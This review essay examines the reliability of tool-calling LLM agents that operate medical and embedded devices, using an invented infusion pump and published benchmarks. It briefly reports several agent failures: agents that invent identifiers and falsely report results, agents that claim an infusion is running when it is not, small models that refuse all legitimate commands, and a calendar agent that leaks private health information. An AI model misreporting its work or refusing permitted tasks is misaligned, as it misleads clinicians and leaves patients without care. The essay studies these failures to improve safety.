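# Wrong operations, wrong order and near-miss parameters: the reliability of tool-calling agents in safety-critical devices

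## Tool-calling agents in devices and three ways their calls fail

A tool-calling agent is a program in which a large language model operates other software or equipment. A language model only produces text, so a developer gives it a list of tools, each standing for one operation, such as setting a rate or starting a pump. The developer also writes ordinary code that finds requests for those tools in the model's output and carries them out. Each request, known as a tool call, names one operation and gives its parameters, such as a dose, a rate, a unit or a device identifier. The agent makes a call, receives a response and chooses the next call, until it completes the task or stops without finishing it. The ordered record of its calls and the device's responses is its trace.

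People can usually reverse an agent's bad edit to a database, but they can't remove a drug once a device has infused it into a vein. Evaluations of agents that operate medical devices, or any embedded devices that move, heat or dose something, should therefore describe the kinds of mistakes the agents make as well as their success rate. An agent can choose the wrong operation, perform the right operations in the wrong order, or give a value that is close to the right one but unacceptable.

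### From an instruction to a command

Most agents run some version of a loop that dates from 2022, in which the model alternates between reasoning, acting and observing the result. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, still call it the dominant design. On a device, one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The software builds the model's input from general instructions, the name, description and parameters of every tool, the present state of the device, and the user's request.
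2. The model writes its output. Part of it is a block in a fixed format, usually JSON (text arranged as named fields and values), that names an operation and its parameters.
3. The software reads the block and applies a schema check, a test that the call has the required fields, names and data types.
4. If the call passes, code specific to that device turns it into a command in the device's own protocol and sends it.
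5. The device acts and responds. The software adds the response to the model's input, and the next turn begins.

The model never controls the device directly. Its calls go to conventional code, which can refuse them or deliberately not act on them. For example, *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) describes a gateway for simulated devices. When the gateway receives a request to set a ventilator's oxygen to 45%, it produces a validated record but sends no command.

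*A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* (Zhou, 2026) describes how a spoken command reaches surgical lights, endoscopes and similar equipment. One program listens for a wake word, a speech recogniser turns what follows into text, and a language model separates medical commands from chatter. The main model then writes a list of tasks in JSON. A planner sorts the tasks into layers, so that tasks with no dependencies run immediately and in parallel, while the tasks that depend on them wait. Before executing each task, a device manager forces brightness and similar levels into their permitted range.

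The planner takes the dependencies between tasks from the model's output and checks them for cycles, but this check cannot detect a dependency that the model left out. If the model omits the fact that dimming a light depends on switching it on, both tasks land in the same layer and run at the same time. The system also starts the tasks as soon as the task list is complete, while the model is still generating its spoken reply, so the reply describes the planned actions rather than what the device did. These problems matter little for a lamp, but they would matter on a dosing device.

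### What exists so far

Zhou's system is a prototype in laboratory testing, and its published speed figures are theoretical estimates. Zhou gives no measured rate of wrong calls.

Park, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured such failures in *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control*. Their agent, VISA, lets a surgeon call up clinical data, CT slices and a 3D lung model by voice, as overlays on the surgical video. VISA controls only what the surgeon sees, though Zhou's paper mistakenly describes it as controlling the da Vinci surgical robot. Park and colleagues tested 240 commands on the recorded operation of one patient. Every processing stage was correct for 65.8% of the commands. The final result was correct in a single pass for 89.2%, because later stages fixed errors such as hearing "CT" as "city". The figure rose to 95.8% when the system could reject an unclear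 command and listen again, up to three times.

That leaves ten failures. In some, the system never accepted the command, and in others it showed the wrong thing. When asked "Could you reduce coronal image?", it chose the wrong operation, moving to a different slice instead of shrinking the view. Park and colleagues score the chosen function and its parameters separately, which few device studies do. They also report 100% for correct order, but that score covers the agent's internal stages (transcribe, correct, route), not the order of operations on the display. The evidence on the order of display operations is limited and less favorable. Of the fifteen commands that combined several actions or data requests, three failed, and all three needed several actions.

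In *VentAgent* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a language model does a far more dangerous job, though only in simulation. It adjusts a ventilator for patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. Every 30 minutes for 24 simulated hours, it sets six values: end-expiratory pressure, oxygen fraction, breathing rate, breath volume, inspiratory time and flow. In a group of 100 virtual patients, the rate of dangerous acidosis in severe cases was 7.98%, compared with 36.57% when the same model had only a few worked examples. The improvement is large, but the rate is still high. The paper describes the agent as decision support with a human in the loop, and says that clinical use would require hardware limits, such as pressure valves, that override it unconditionally.

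*Learn more about an AI agent that's live in UHealth's ORs* (Paone, 2026) describes an agent used in operating rooms at the University of Miami's health system to draft operative notes from surgical video. None of these four systems lets a language model control a device attached to a living patient.

### An invented pump

The following example is invented and is not a clinical protocol. An infusion pump pushes fluid from a bag into a patient's vein. A doctor has ordered 8 micrograms of a drug per minute, and the bag holds 80 micrograms per millilitre. The pump takes its rate in millilitres per hour, so the right setting is

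8 × 60 / 80 = 6.0 mL/h.

The agent has seven tools. `read_order` fetches the prescription, `scan_patient` reads the wristband, `select_drug` records on the pump which drug is in the bag, `set_rate` stores a rate, `give_bolus` delivers a stated volume at once, and `start` and `pause` control the infusion. A correct trace is `read_order`, `scan_patient`, `select_drug`, `set_rate` with 6.0, `start`. The pump keeps the last stored rate in memory, which was 20 mL/h for the previous patient.

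Suppose the agent passes the correct number, 6.0, but calls `give_bolus` instead of `set_rate`. The patient receives an hour's dose, 6 mL or 480 micrograms, all at once.

If the agent makes all the right calls but puts `start` before `set_rate`, the pump begins at the previous patient's 20 mL/h. This delivers 20 × 80 / 60 = 26.7 micrograms per minute, more than three times the order, until `set_rate` arrives. The display then reads 6.0, and the pump's final settings show no sign of the error.

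The agent could also make the calls in the right order but set the rate to 9.0 mL/h, which is ordinary for this pump. The patient would then get 12 micrograms per minute, 50% more than the doctor ordered.

### Definitions, and a rule for mixed cases

A *wrong operation* is a call to an operation that is not acceptable for the task in the device's current state, whatever its parameters. A *wrong order* is a trace in which every operation belongs to the task but the sequence breaks a rule about which operations must come first. A *near-miss parameter* is a value that has the right form and resembles the right value but is not acceptable for this task or patient. Hospitals also use "near miss" for an event that almost caused harm, whereas a near-miss parameter can cause considerable harm.

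Values such as "six" or 60,000 mL/h are also parameter errors, but not near misses. A schema check rejects "six", and a range check, which tests whether a value lies within fixed limits for the device or drug, rejects 60,000 mL/h.

The definitions overlap. When the agent calls `start` too early, `start` is not acceptable in the pump's present state, so on a literal reading it is a wrong operation as well. Three questions settle such cases. Put them to the first faulty call in the trace, in this order, and let the first "no" name the fault:

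1. Could this operation, with some parameter values, still have a place in an acceptable trace from here on, using the calls the agent has available? If not, it is a wrong operation.
2. Has everything that must come before it already happened? If not, it is a wrong order.
3. Are its values acceptable? If not, it is a parameter fault.

An early `start` passes the first question but fails the second. A `start` while the pump is signalling air in the line fails the first, because the agent has no tool that clears the air. If the agent calls `set_rate` with 9.0 before `select_drug`, the label is wrong order. The log should record the bad value as a second fault, because fixing the order would not correct it.

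We start with the first faulty call because later ones often follow from it. In the `give_bolus` example, the agent never stored a rate, and the same mistake also makes the pump run at 20 mL/h when the agent then calls `start`. The first fault may not be the most harmful one, so severity needs its own column.

### How the tool list moves the border

Whether a fault counts as a wrong operation or a wrong parameter depends on how the developer divides the device's functions into tools. If the agent picks the wrong drug, the fault is in a parameter when `select_drug` takes a drug code, but it is a wrong operation when each drug has its own tool, even though the patient gets the same wrong drug. A developer could also merge `set_rate` and `give_bolus` into one `deliver` tool with a mode setting, which would turn the bolus mistake above into a parameter fault. The ventilator agent of Hao and colleagues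 is the extreme case. It writes the same six numbers every time and has no operations to choose among, so a wrong-operation rate of zero would not be evidence of its quality.

Comparing two agents' wrong-operation rates means little unless the agents share a tool list. A team should settle on the list before it starts counting errors. It should also log each fault's physical effect, such as the wrong drug or the wrong amount, because that stays the same if someone later splits or merges tools.

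How a device's functions are divided into tools also affects the agent's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026), a paper on agents for health records, points out that tool names, signatures and descriptions shape the actions open to an agent and make the choice among them less ambiguous. If the tools are separate, software can withhold the ones that don't apply. Zhou's system does something similar, dropping instructions for equipment that is not connected or that the current phase of surgery does not need. But Albayaydh and colleagues report that failure rates generally rise with the size and diversity of the tool set, and in *ToolScan*, Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024) saw models confuse tools with similar names and purposes.

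When a parameter is a code, the agent may invent one. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory analytics agent whose tools accepted any text as an identifier. Across 72 calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers. In one case the database had no records under the invented name, and the agent reported that the station had no defects. For a pump, it is probably sensible to have a separate tool for each kind of physical action and to specify drugs by codes from a closed list.

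### Omitted, repeated and wrong-patient calls

An agent that calls `start` without ever calling `set_rate` breaks the rule that `set_rate` comes first, so the omission counts as wrong order. An agent that sets the rate but never starts the pump is harder to classify, because none of its calls is wrong. The simplest solution is to treat the agent's closing report as the last event in the trace and require `start` before it, so that all omissions of required calls count as wrong order.

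*MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents' traces comply with procedure manuals, found that missing required calls were by far the most common failure. Pure ordering violations, where the agent made the right calls in the wrong sequence, accounted for 250 failed checks, or 2% of the total. A wrong-order rate that combined the two would therefore mostly measure omissions, so they need separate sub-labels. However, *MANTRA* also counts a call as missing if the agent made it with the wrong arguments, so `set_rate` with 9.0 would appear as a missing `set_rate` with 6.0. Some of the missing calls are therefore parameter faults. The benchmark also has a class for forbidden calls, most of which change something without a check that the manual requires first. On the pump, an example would be `start` without `scan_patient`, which counts as wrong order under the three questions.

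Whether a repeated call is a fault depends on the operation. Calling `set_rate` with 6.0 a second time changes nothing, so it is a fault only if a rule forbids it. Giving an ordered bolus twice doubles the dose. No acceptable trace includes the second `give_bolus`, whatever its volume, so that call is a wrong operation. An agent that understands the task could easily make this error if the device's response to the first call is lost and the agent tries again.

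A call that carries the identifier of another patient, or of the pump at the next bed, has a near-miss parameter. The identifier has the right form and may differ from the correct one by a single digit. Unlike a rate, an identifier has no tolerance, so any difference from the intended value is unacceptable. If the agent skipped `scan_patient`, the earlier fault is a wrong-order failure. The worst version starts at `read_order`, when the agent fetches the wrong patient's prescription and every later value matches it.

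### Comparison with finer taxonomies

Researchers have produced many finer classifications. Albayaydh and colleagues collected over sixty named error categories from the 27 papers they reviewed and merged them into six clusters, though they acknowledge that another team might group them differently.

Kokane and colleagues sort tool-calling errors into seven types: insufficient calls, repeated calls, wrong parameter values, wrong parameter names, wrong parameter types, invented tool names and invalid format. A schema check should reject the last four, and the study's test environment does stop them before execution. The models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, so their error rates are out of date, but the categories are still used. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) distinguishes calls to an existing but unsuitable tool from calls to one that doesn't exist. Device builders need this distinction because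 only a call to an existing tool can make the device act. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) divides parameter failures into five kinds. One is an extra parameter that the user never mentioned, which is easy to miss when attention is on the rate.

By contrast, *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, lists 21 failure modes with 50 sub-labels. It covers agents in general and takes deliberate attacks into account. The definitions apply to the pump roughly as follows.

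| Fault on the pump | Three-way split | Kokane and colleagues | *AgentDoG2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| `give_bolus` in place of `set_rate` | wrong operation | insufficient calls, for the missing `set_rate` | improper tool use |
| `start` before `set_rate` | wrong order | no category | flawed planning, or procedural deviation |
| 9.0 mL/h in place of 6.0 | near-miss parameter | wrong parameter value | improper tool use |
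| `start` with no `set_rate` at all | wrong order (omission) | insufficient calls | procedural deviation |
| An ordered bolus given twice | wrong operation (repeat) | repeated call | wasteful execution, a poor fit |
| Another patient's identifier | near-miss parameter (identity) | wrong parameter value | action scope overreach |

Kokane and colleagues have no category for the early `start`, although it more than triples the dose. *AgentDoG2* has two that cover it, but it puts the bolus mistake and the 9.0 mL/h mistake under one main heading and separates them only in the sub-labels. A device builder needs that distinction at the main level, because catching each mistake takes different knowledge. A list of permitted operations for each device state catches the bolus. Catching the early `start` takes a rule about sequence and a memory of earlier calls, and catching 9.0 takes this patient's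 order and the concentration in the bag. These differences are the main argument for the three-way split. Applying the split also requires only the trace and a description of correct behaviour, with no guess about what happened inside the model.

This classification does not record why a call failed. *ToolFailBench* (2026), by contrast, has a label for agents that call a tool and then ignore the data it returns. A pump agent that reads an order for 8 micrograms per minute but uses a remembered value of 12 will set 9.0 mL/h. An agent that reads the order correctly but miscalculates can set the same rate. Both errors get the same label here, although they need different repairs. Albayaydh and colleagues describe another cause of this type of failure: when a request lacks a required value, models tend to invent a plausible one instead of asking for it. If nobody states the concentration and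 the agent assumes 160 micrograms per millilitre, it sets 3.0 mL/h and the patient gets half the dose.

False reports also fall outside these three categories. If `start` fails and the agent tells the nurse that the infusion is running, the agent still attempted the right operation with the right values. *AgentDoG2* reserves six of its 21 modes for failures of output and reporting, and anyone judging a pump agent needs to at least compare what the agent told the nurse with the pump's own log.

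## Writing down which operations, orders and values are acceptable

A rate of 9.0 mL/h is wrong for the patient in the pump example, but the same call would be right for a patient whose doctor had ordered 12 micrograms per minute. A check can only detect a wrong rate, an early `start` or an unwanted bolus by comparing the call with a description of what the task requires. An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another agent's trace is correct and safe, needs this description too. Without it, the judge relies on whatever it learned about infusion pumps in training, which nobody on the team has reviewed.

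*A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) classifies human operators' errors by where they depart from a formal model of the correct task. The model can give each activity conditions for starting, repeating and being complete, and it also records whether the steps have a fixed order. A specification for an agent needs all of these. One that contains only starting conditions, for example, may not rule out a second bolus.

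### From harms to rules

It is safer for a team to base its rules on the harms the device could do to the patient. The team lists these harms, traces each one to the calls that could cause it and the circumstances in which they would, and writes one rule for each cause. If the team instead turned each instruction in the device manual into a rule, it would miss any mistake that the manual's author never imagined.

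System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard-analysis method that engineers use for aircraft and cars, provides a systematic way to specify which operations, orders and values are acceptable. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure (what commands what, and what feedback comes back), identify the unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that lead to losses. The third step matters most here because a tool call is a control action.

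The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". Its main example is an automatic aircraft brake. Braking is correct after landing but dangerous during takeoff, so an analyst has to write down the context along with the action. A full entry lists the controller, the kind of unsafe action, the action, the context and the hazard.

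The pump has at least four hazards:

- H1: the patient receives the drug faster than ordered.
- H2: the patient receives it more slowly than ordered, or not at all.
- H3: the patient receives a drug ordered for somebody else, or the wrong drug.
- H4: air enters the vein.

One entry would be "The agent gives `start` while the pump still holds the previous patient's rate [H1, H2]." Reversing that context gives the rule that the agent may call `start` only after it has set a rate for the current patient.

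STPA asks the analyst to consider four kinds of unsafe action for every operation. They match the three failures only in part.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example on the pump | Failure in the three-way split |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | no `set_rate` before `start` [H1, H2] | wrong order (omission) |
| Given when unsafe | `give_bolus` when the order has no bolus [H1] | wrong operation |
| | `set_rate` with 9.0 instead of 6.0 [H1] | near-miss parameter |
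| Too early, too late or out of order | `start` before `set_rate` [H1, H2] | wrong order |
| | `start` an hour late [H2] | none |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | `pause` while the patient still needs the drug [H2] | wrong operation |
| | `pause` an hour after the infusion should have ended [H1] | none |

The specification also needs time limits, because the three-way split doesn't cover lateness. An agent that waits an hour before calling `start` may make all the right calls in the right order with the right values, while the patient goes without the drug. Setting time limits can also show that the agent should not be given a particular task. If air must stop moving within a second, a language model that takes several seconds to answer can't be responsible for stopping it, so the pump has to do it.

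STPA puts wrong operations and near-miss parameters under one heading, "given when unsafe". Leveson and Thomas subdivide it into actions that are never safe in the given context, actions that are too large or too small, and actions in the wrong direction. A rate of 9.0 is too large, but another patient's identifier is neither too large nor in the wrong direction, so a team that relied on the subdivisions alone could overlook it. Leveson and Thomas say that their four main kinds are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe action fits under one of them, but a team could still fail to think of some contexts.

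The category "stopped too soon or applied too long" covers only actions that have a duration. This pump has separate `start` and `pause` calls, so the handbook would treat an infusion that runs too long as a `pause` given too late. The result is the same either way. False reports to the nurse are feedback rather than control actions, so the analyst should pick them up in the fourth step, which considers missing and incorrect feedback.

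Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an unsafe action in the analysis even when a safeguard exists. The pump may have a drug library, a stored set of limits for each drug, that would stop some overdoses. The rule against the overdose still belongs in the specification, since the library may have no entry for this drug or a limit too high for this patient.

### STPA applied to an agent's tool calls

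*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to software agents. Its example is a calendar agent with tools to list events, change an event and send an email. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. Listing events and sending email are both ordinary operations, but the agent causes harm by carrying private information from one to the other.

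To anticipate such cases, Doshi and colleagues first list everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it, and what each of them values. They then identify a possible loss for each value, such as a leak of private information for someone who values privacy. Next they ask what behaviour could cause each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write a requirement for each of those. Finally, they turn each requirement into a specification that a program can check. For example, the requirement that the agent promptly notify attendees of a change becomes a rule that an email to every attendee must directly follow each update.

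Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four tiers. Some sequences of calls are forbidden, some are compulsory, some are allowed without confirmation, and the rest need the user's confirmation. On the pump, `give_bolus` without a bolus order would be forbidden and `set_rate` before `start` would be compulsory. The agent could call `read_order` freely, but a nurse might have to confirm a change of rate during an infusion. Doshi and colleagues want a program independent of the agent to enforce these rules, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent following its instructions.

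They tested the idea with Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches every case up to a chosen size. The analyser quickly found traces that leaked private data without the rules but found none with them, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. This is good evidence that the rules work within the model, but little evidence of how a real agent would behave, because the test involved no language model or real tools. The program that would intercept calls is future work, and so is any measurement of how many risky interactions the process finds or how often it interrupts users. The worked example also doesn't go through the four kinds of unsafe control action, so the paper provides no evidence on whether those prompts help a team find hazards it would otherwise miss.

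Doshi and colleagues write that an agent in a safety-critical setting may warrant very limited autonomy or no role at all.

### An older precedent from nuclear control rooms

Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make mistakes in running a plant, had to classify wrong actions decades before language models existed. Writers on the subject often credit Swain and Guttmann, who wrote a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with separating errors of selection, sequence, timing and quantity. The NRC's October 1980 draft of the handbook divides errors differently. Its five categories are:

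- omission, where a person leaves out a step
- commission, where a person performs a step incorrectly
- an extraneous act, where a person adds a step that doesn't belong
- a sequential error, where a person performs a step out of sequence
- a time error, where a person acts too early or too late.

The list includes sequence and timing but not selection or quantity. Selection does appear in a companion guide by Bell and Swain, the NRC's 1983 procedure for analysing human reliability, which uses the term for operating the wrong switch on a panel. The 1980 draft covers quantity through its definition of error, which counts an action as an error only if it falls outside the limits the system can tolerate.

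The older scheme covers all three failures. Its selection errors and extraneous acts correspond to wrong operations, its sequential errors to wrong order, and its values outside the tolerance to near-miss parameters. It also includes time errors, which the three-way split leaves out.

Bell and Swain's analysts noted that an operator might choose the wrong switch, but they usually didn't predict which one, because a control room has so many. A pump agent has only seven tools. The correct trace has five calls, and at each one the agent could choose any of six other tools, which makes 30 possible substitutions, few enough for a team to go through in an afternoon.

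The 1980 draft also points out that narrower limits make errors more likely. A team could therefore lower an agent's rate of near-miss parameters by widening the tolerance, with no change in what the patient receives. Clinicians should set the tolerance on medical grounds before anyone counts errors.

Swain and Guttmann also rank ways of imposing limits. Physical barriers are the most effective, followed by fixed marks on instruments. Warnings and habits instilled by training are near the bottom, although they note in the draft that the less effective kinds tend to be more common. The ranking concerns people, but it has a fairly clear parallel in agents. A rule that exists only in the agent's instructions is like a warning sign, while code that blocks the call is closer to a barrier.

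### What ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 ask for

Makers of medical devices already have to do much of this work under two international standards. ISO 14971, on risk management, requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risk from each, reduce unacceptable risks, and check that the measures work. It traces harm from a hazard through a sequence of events to a hazardous situation and then to the harm itself. The amended edition of IEC's *Medical device software* (2006), usually known as IEC 62304, uses the same chain. On the pump, the hazard is a potent drug, and the sequence of events is a `start` before `set_rate`. The hazardous situation is a patient connected to a pump running at 20 mL/h, and the harm is any injury the overdose causes.

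IEC 62304 covers how a manufacturer develops software, including planning, requirements analysis and architectural design. The pump's rules would be software requirements, and each should be traceable to the hazard it controls. The standard also sorts software into three safety classes, which determine how much of this work the manufacturer must do and document. Software is in class C if its failure could cause death or serious injury, class B if it could cause only lesser injuries, and class A if it can't cause injury. According to the *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* from LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, software starts in class C. The manufacturer then assesses whether a failure could create a hazardous situation and how effective the risk controls outside the software would be.

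IEC 62304 and ISO 14971 use the probability of a software failure differently. The 2006 text of IEC 62304 required manufacturers to assume a probability of 100% for any software malfunction that could result in a hazard. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, many readers applied this to every risk calculation, which made the risk of almost any standalone software unacceptable. Under IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015), manufacturers must still assume 100% when they choose the safety class, but they can use realistic probabilities when they estimate risk under ISO 14971.

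The team classifies the pump software by assuming that it will fail, perhaps by sending `give_bolus` instead of `set_rate`, and asking what outside the software would protect the patient. A check that runs inside the same software doesn't count. To estimate the risk, the team also needs a probability of failure. Johner Institute suggests assuming that new software fails in at most 1 in 100 uses if the developers followed good practice and their tests ran nearly all of the code. This is a consultant's rule of thumb for conventional programs, and it shouldn't be applied to a language model, because tests can run every line of the code around a model and still cover only a tiny part of what the model might write.

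The team has to measure the agent's failure rate instead. Suppose it finds that the agent requests a harmful pump rate in 1 of 100 tasks and that a check misses 1 in 20 of those errors. The pump would then run at a harmful rate in 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of tasks, or 1 in 2,000. Until the team has measurements, the cautious choice is to set the probability of agent failure to 1 in the risk estimate as well, which leaves all of the safety to the checks and the hardware.

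Both versions of IEC 62304 predate tool-calling agents. The 2015 amendment mentions work on a second edition, so a team should find out which edition its regulator recognises.

### The rules for the pump

The rules below cover one task, which begins when the nurse asks the agent to start the ordered infusion and ends when the agent reports that the infusion is running. The order is for 8 micrograms per minute, with no bolus. In this example, the drug supports the patient's blood pressure, so stopping it suddenly is dangerous.

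The first table lists the operations allowed in each state of the pump. Anything missing from a row is a wrong operation in that state.

| State of the pump | Operations allowed |
|---|---|
| Stopped, no alarm | `read_order`, `scan_patient`, `select_drug`, `set_rate`, `start`, `pause` (no effect) |
| Running, no alarm | `read_order`, `scan_patient`, `set_rate`; `pause` only if a clinician asks for it |
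| Air in the line | `read_order`, `scan_patient`, `pause` |

No row includes `give_bolus` because the order has no bolus. If it had one, `give_bolus` would be allowed only until the pump logged the bolus as delivered. This prevents a second dose when the response to the first call is lost. The state has to come from the pump, because an agent that has lost track of what happened will also be wrong about the state.

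The second row reflects that stopping the device is not always safe with this drug. Many developers would allow `pause` at any time because they assume stopping a device is always safe, but which actions are dangerous depends on the context.

The second table contains the precedence rules, meaning what must already have happened in this task before each call.

| Call | What must come first | Error it prevents |
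|---|---|---|
| `select_drug` | `read_order` and `scan_patient`, in either order | wrong drug or wrong patient |
| `set_rate` | `select_drug` | a rate calculated for a different drug or concentration |
| `start` | `set_rate`, after the latest `select_drug` | running at the previous patient's rate |
| Closing report | `start`, with the pump still running | a patient left without the drug |

The five calls can come in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders, and these rules accept two of them. A check that compared each trace with a single reference answer would accept only one, and would raise a false alarm whenever the agent scanned the wristband before reading the order, which is harmless.

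The table also needs a time limit, because the doctor may change the order while the agent is working. The team might require the agent to call `read_order` again before `start` if more than ten minutes have passed since it last read the order.

The third table sets a tolerance for each parameter.

| Parameter | Intended value | Tolerance | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 6.0 mL/h | 5% either way | 5.7 to 6.3 mL/h |
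| Unit of the rate | mL/h | none | mL/h only |
| Drug code, one for each drug and concentration | the code that matches the order and the bag | none | exact match |
| Patient identifier | the same on the wristband and the order | none | exact match |

A 5% tolerance on 6.0 mL/h accepts rates from 5.7 to 6.3 mL/h, or 7.6 to 8.4 micrograms per minute at 80 micrograms per millilitre. The 5% is an invented figure, and a real tolerance has to account for the pump's accuracy. If the mechanism can deliver 5% more than its setting, a setting of 6.3 mL/h could deliver 6.6 mL/h, which is 10% above the order.

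A percentage tolerance also causes trouble at low rates. Suppose the pump accepts rates in steps of 0.1 mL/h and an order works out to 0.55 mL/h. The accepted range is about 0.52 to 0.58, but the nearest settings are 0.5 and 0.6, so the check would reject every rate the agent could set. The team could use a finer pump, a more dilute bag or a wider tolerance at low rates, but a clinician must choose before the pump is in use.

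### How rules go wrong, and how to review them

Someone has to turn the hospital's written procedures into rules like these, and a language model may get many of the rules wrong. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, call specification the bottleneck of the whole field. On one benchmark, language models translated descriptions into PDDL, a formal language that defines actions by their preconditions and effects, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the original meaning. Dantas and colleagues searched for studies in May 2026, so the figures predate the current models, which may well do better. They also rate the evidence for seven of the review's nine main claims as very low in certainty.

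The type of error matters more than the exact percentage. The translations usually had valid syntax, so a program would load them without reporting an error and enforce the wrong rule. People make the same mistake. Suppose the procedure requires staff to check the patient's wristband before starting the infusion, and a developer writes that `scan_patient` must appear before `start`. If the log covers a whole day, a scan from the morning satisfies this rule in the evening, when the pump is attached to somebody else. The precedence table avoids the problem by counting only calls made in the current task.

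Something similar happens in the calendar example. Doshi and colleagues require the agent to notify attendees *promptly*, but their specification says that the emails must *directly follow* the update. An agent that changed the meeting and then waited a day before sending the emails would satisfy the specification but not the requirement. This mistake is easy to make in any notation that describes only the order of events, including basic forms of temporal logic, a formal language for stating what happens before or after something else.

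Other errors arise when a procedure leaves something out because every nurse knows it. For both written procedures and unwritten practice, Bell and Swain recommend a talk-through, in which the analyst questions an experienced operator about each step until the analyst could perform the task or at least fully understand it. For the pump, a developer might ask a nurse what happens when the bag runs out halfway, or when a doctor changes the order by telephone. Any answer that doesn't fit the tables shows that a rule is missing.

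The links between rules and hazards can also be used to test the specification, which has a gap if any hazard has no rule. When an unsafe action has no corresponding hazard, Leveson and Thomas advise looking for one the team missed. A rule that nobody can connect to any harm may produce only false alarms.

A computer can also help with the review. Doshi and colleagues used Alloy to check whether any trace could obey the rules and still cause harm, and whether the rules still allowed any useful trace. The second check is easy to forget, but it would expose the low-rate problem above. For a device with seven tools, a short program can do both checks by brute force. There are 7⁵ = 16,807 possible sequences of five calls, and the program can print every one that the rules accept as a complete task. If there are no alarms or clinicians' requests and every value is correct, the list should contain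 exactly two traces.

Surprises are likely in longer sequences and in those with alarms. If the last precedence rule required only an earlier `start`, the list would include a trace in which the agent starts the pump, pauses it because of an air alarm, and then reports that the infusion is running. A nurse who has never seen a formal rule could read that trace and object to it.

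## Detecting a wrong operation

An agent may call `give_bolus` when it isn't in the pump's table of allowed operations, or make some other unwanted call. Four kinds of check can stop such calls, and how well each works depends on why the model chose the wrong operation.

### How a model comes to choose the wrong operation

Overlapping tool descriptions are one cause of wrong operations. Suppose a developer describes `give_bolus` as "delivers the drug to the patient" and `start` as "begins delivering the drug". Both fit a nurse's request to "give her the drug now", so the model has little basis for choosing between them.

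Verbs with two readings cause similar trouble. If the pump is running at 6.0 mL/h, "reduce by 2" means 4.0 mL/h and "reduce to 2" means 2.0 mL/h, and a speech recogniser can easily confuse "by" and "to". If one tool lowers the rate by an amount and another sets it outright, this error leads the model to call the wrong tool. The surgical assistant that Park and colleagues tested misinterpreted the same verb in a request to reduce an image.

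A model may also lack the tool it needs and use a similar one, or act on a request that it should have refused.

Choosing the wrong tool seems to account for a good part of agents' failures in clinical work. *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 107 clinical tasks, with five tools for working with scans, pathology slides and reports. The best model answered 31.54% correctly. When the researchers supplied the right tool at each step and left the model to write the parameters and the answer, accuracy improved by up to 35%. Part of that gain probably came from reducing another common failure, stopping too early, because an agent that is told its next tool is more likely to continue.

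### Acting on impossible requests

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) studies Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system already in use. Wactorz calls a language model for five jobs, from sorting requests to writing code. The researchers tested nine models on all five, with 280 cases per model. In the job relevant here, the model receives a request and a list of every device on the site. It must return the right device commands, or an empty list if no device matches.

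This part had 116 cases, based on the devices in a real household and a real office. Of the requests, 77 were possible and 39 were impossible because the site had no such device. Some impossible requests named a device found only at the other site, some named a device found at neither, and twelve used a plausible name for an absent device. Any command in response to an impossible request is a wrong operation.

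Kasnesis and colleagues measured how often each model issued any command on the 39 impossible requests, and how often it issued all the right commands and no extra ones on the other 77. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Model | Right commands on 77 possible requests | Acted on 39 impossible requests | Acted on 12 plausible names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
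| Qwen3.5 2B | 59 | 26 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma4 E2B | 60 | 34 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 0 | 0 |

Gemma4 E2B got all twelve plausible names wrong, although its instructions prohibited substituting another device and stated that "Acting on the wrong device is far worse than doing nothing." The larger Gemma4 E4B still acted on three of the twelve, while the 12B and 26B versions acted on none.

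Qwen3.5 0.8B has a perfect score on impossible requests because it returned an empty list in all 116 cases. It would have scored the same if it had ignored the requests. Overall accuracy also hides this failure, because the empty list was the right answer in 39 of the 116 cases. The model therefore scored 33.6%, and it would have scored higher on a test set with a larger share of impossible requests. Qwen3.5 4B failed in a similar way, returning an empty list for 56 of the 77 requests it should have carried out.

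The same thing happened in a test of voice commands in cars. In *From Intent to Action*, Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, 161 commands that it should not have executed immediately and 41 that it should have. With general advice about vehicle safety, the model executed none of the 161 but also refused all 41. With detailed rules, it wrongly executed six but refused only 17 of the 41. A team that looked only at wrong executions would conclude that the detailed rules had made the agent worse. Similarly, a pump agent that refuses every `start` performs no wrong operations, but it leaves the patient without the drug.

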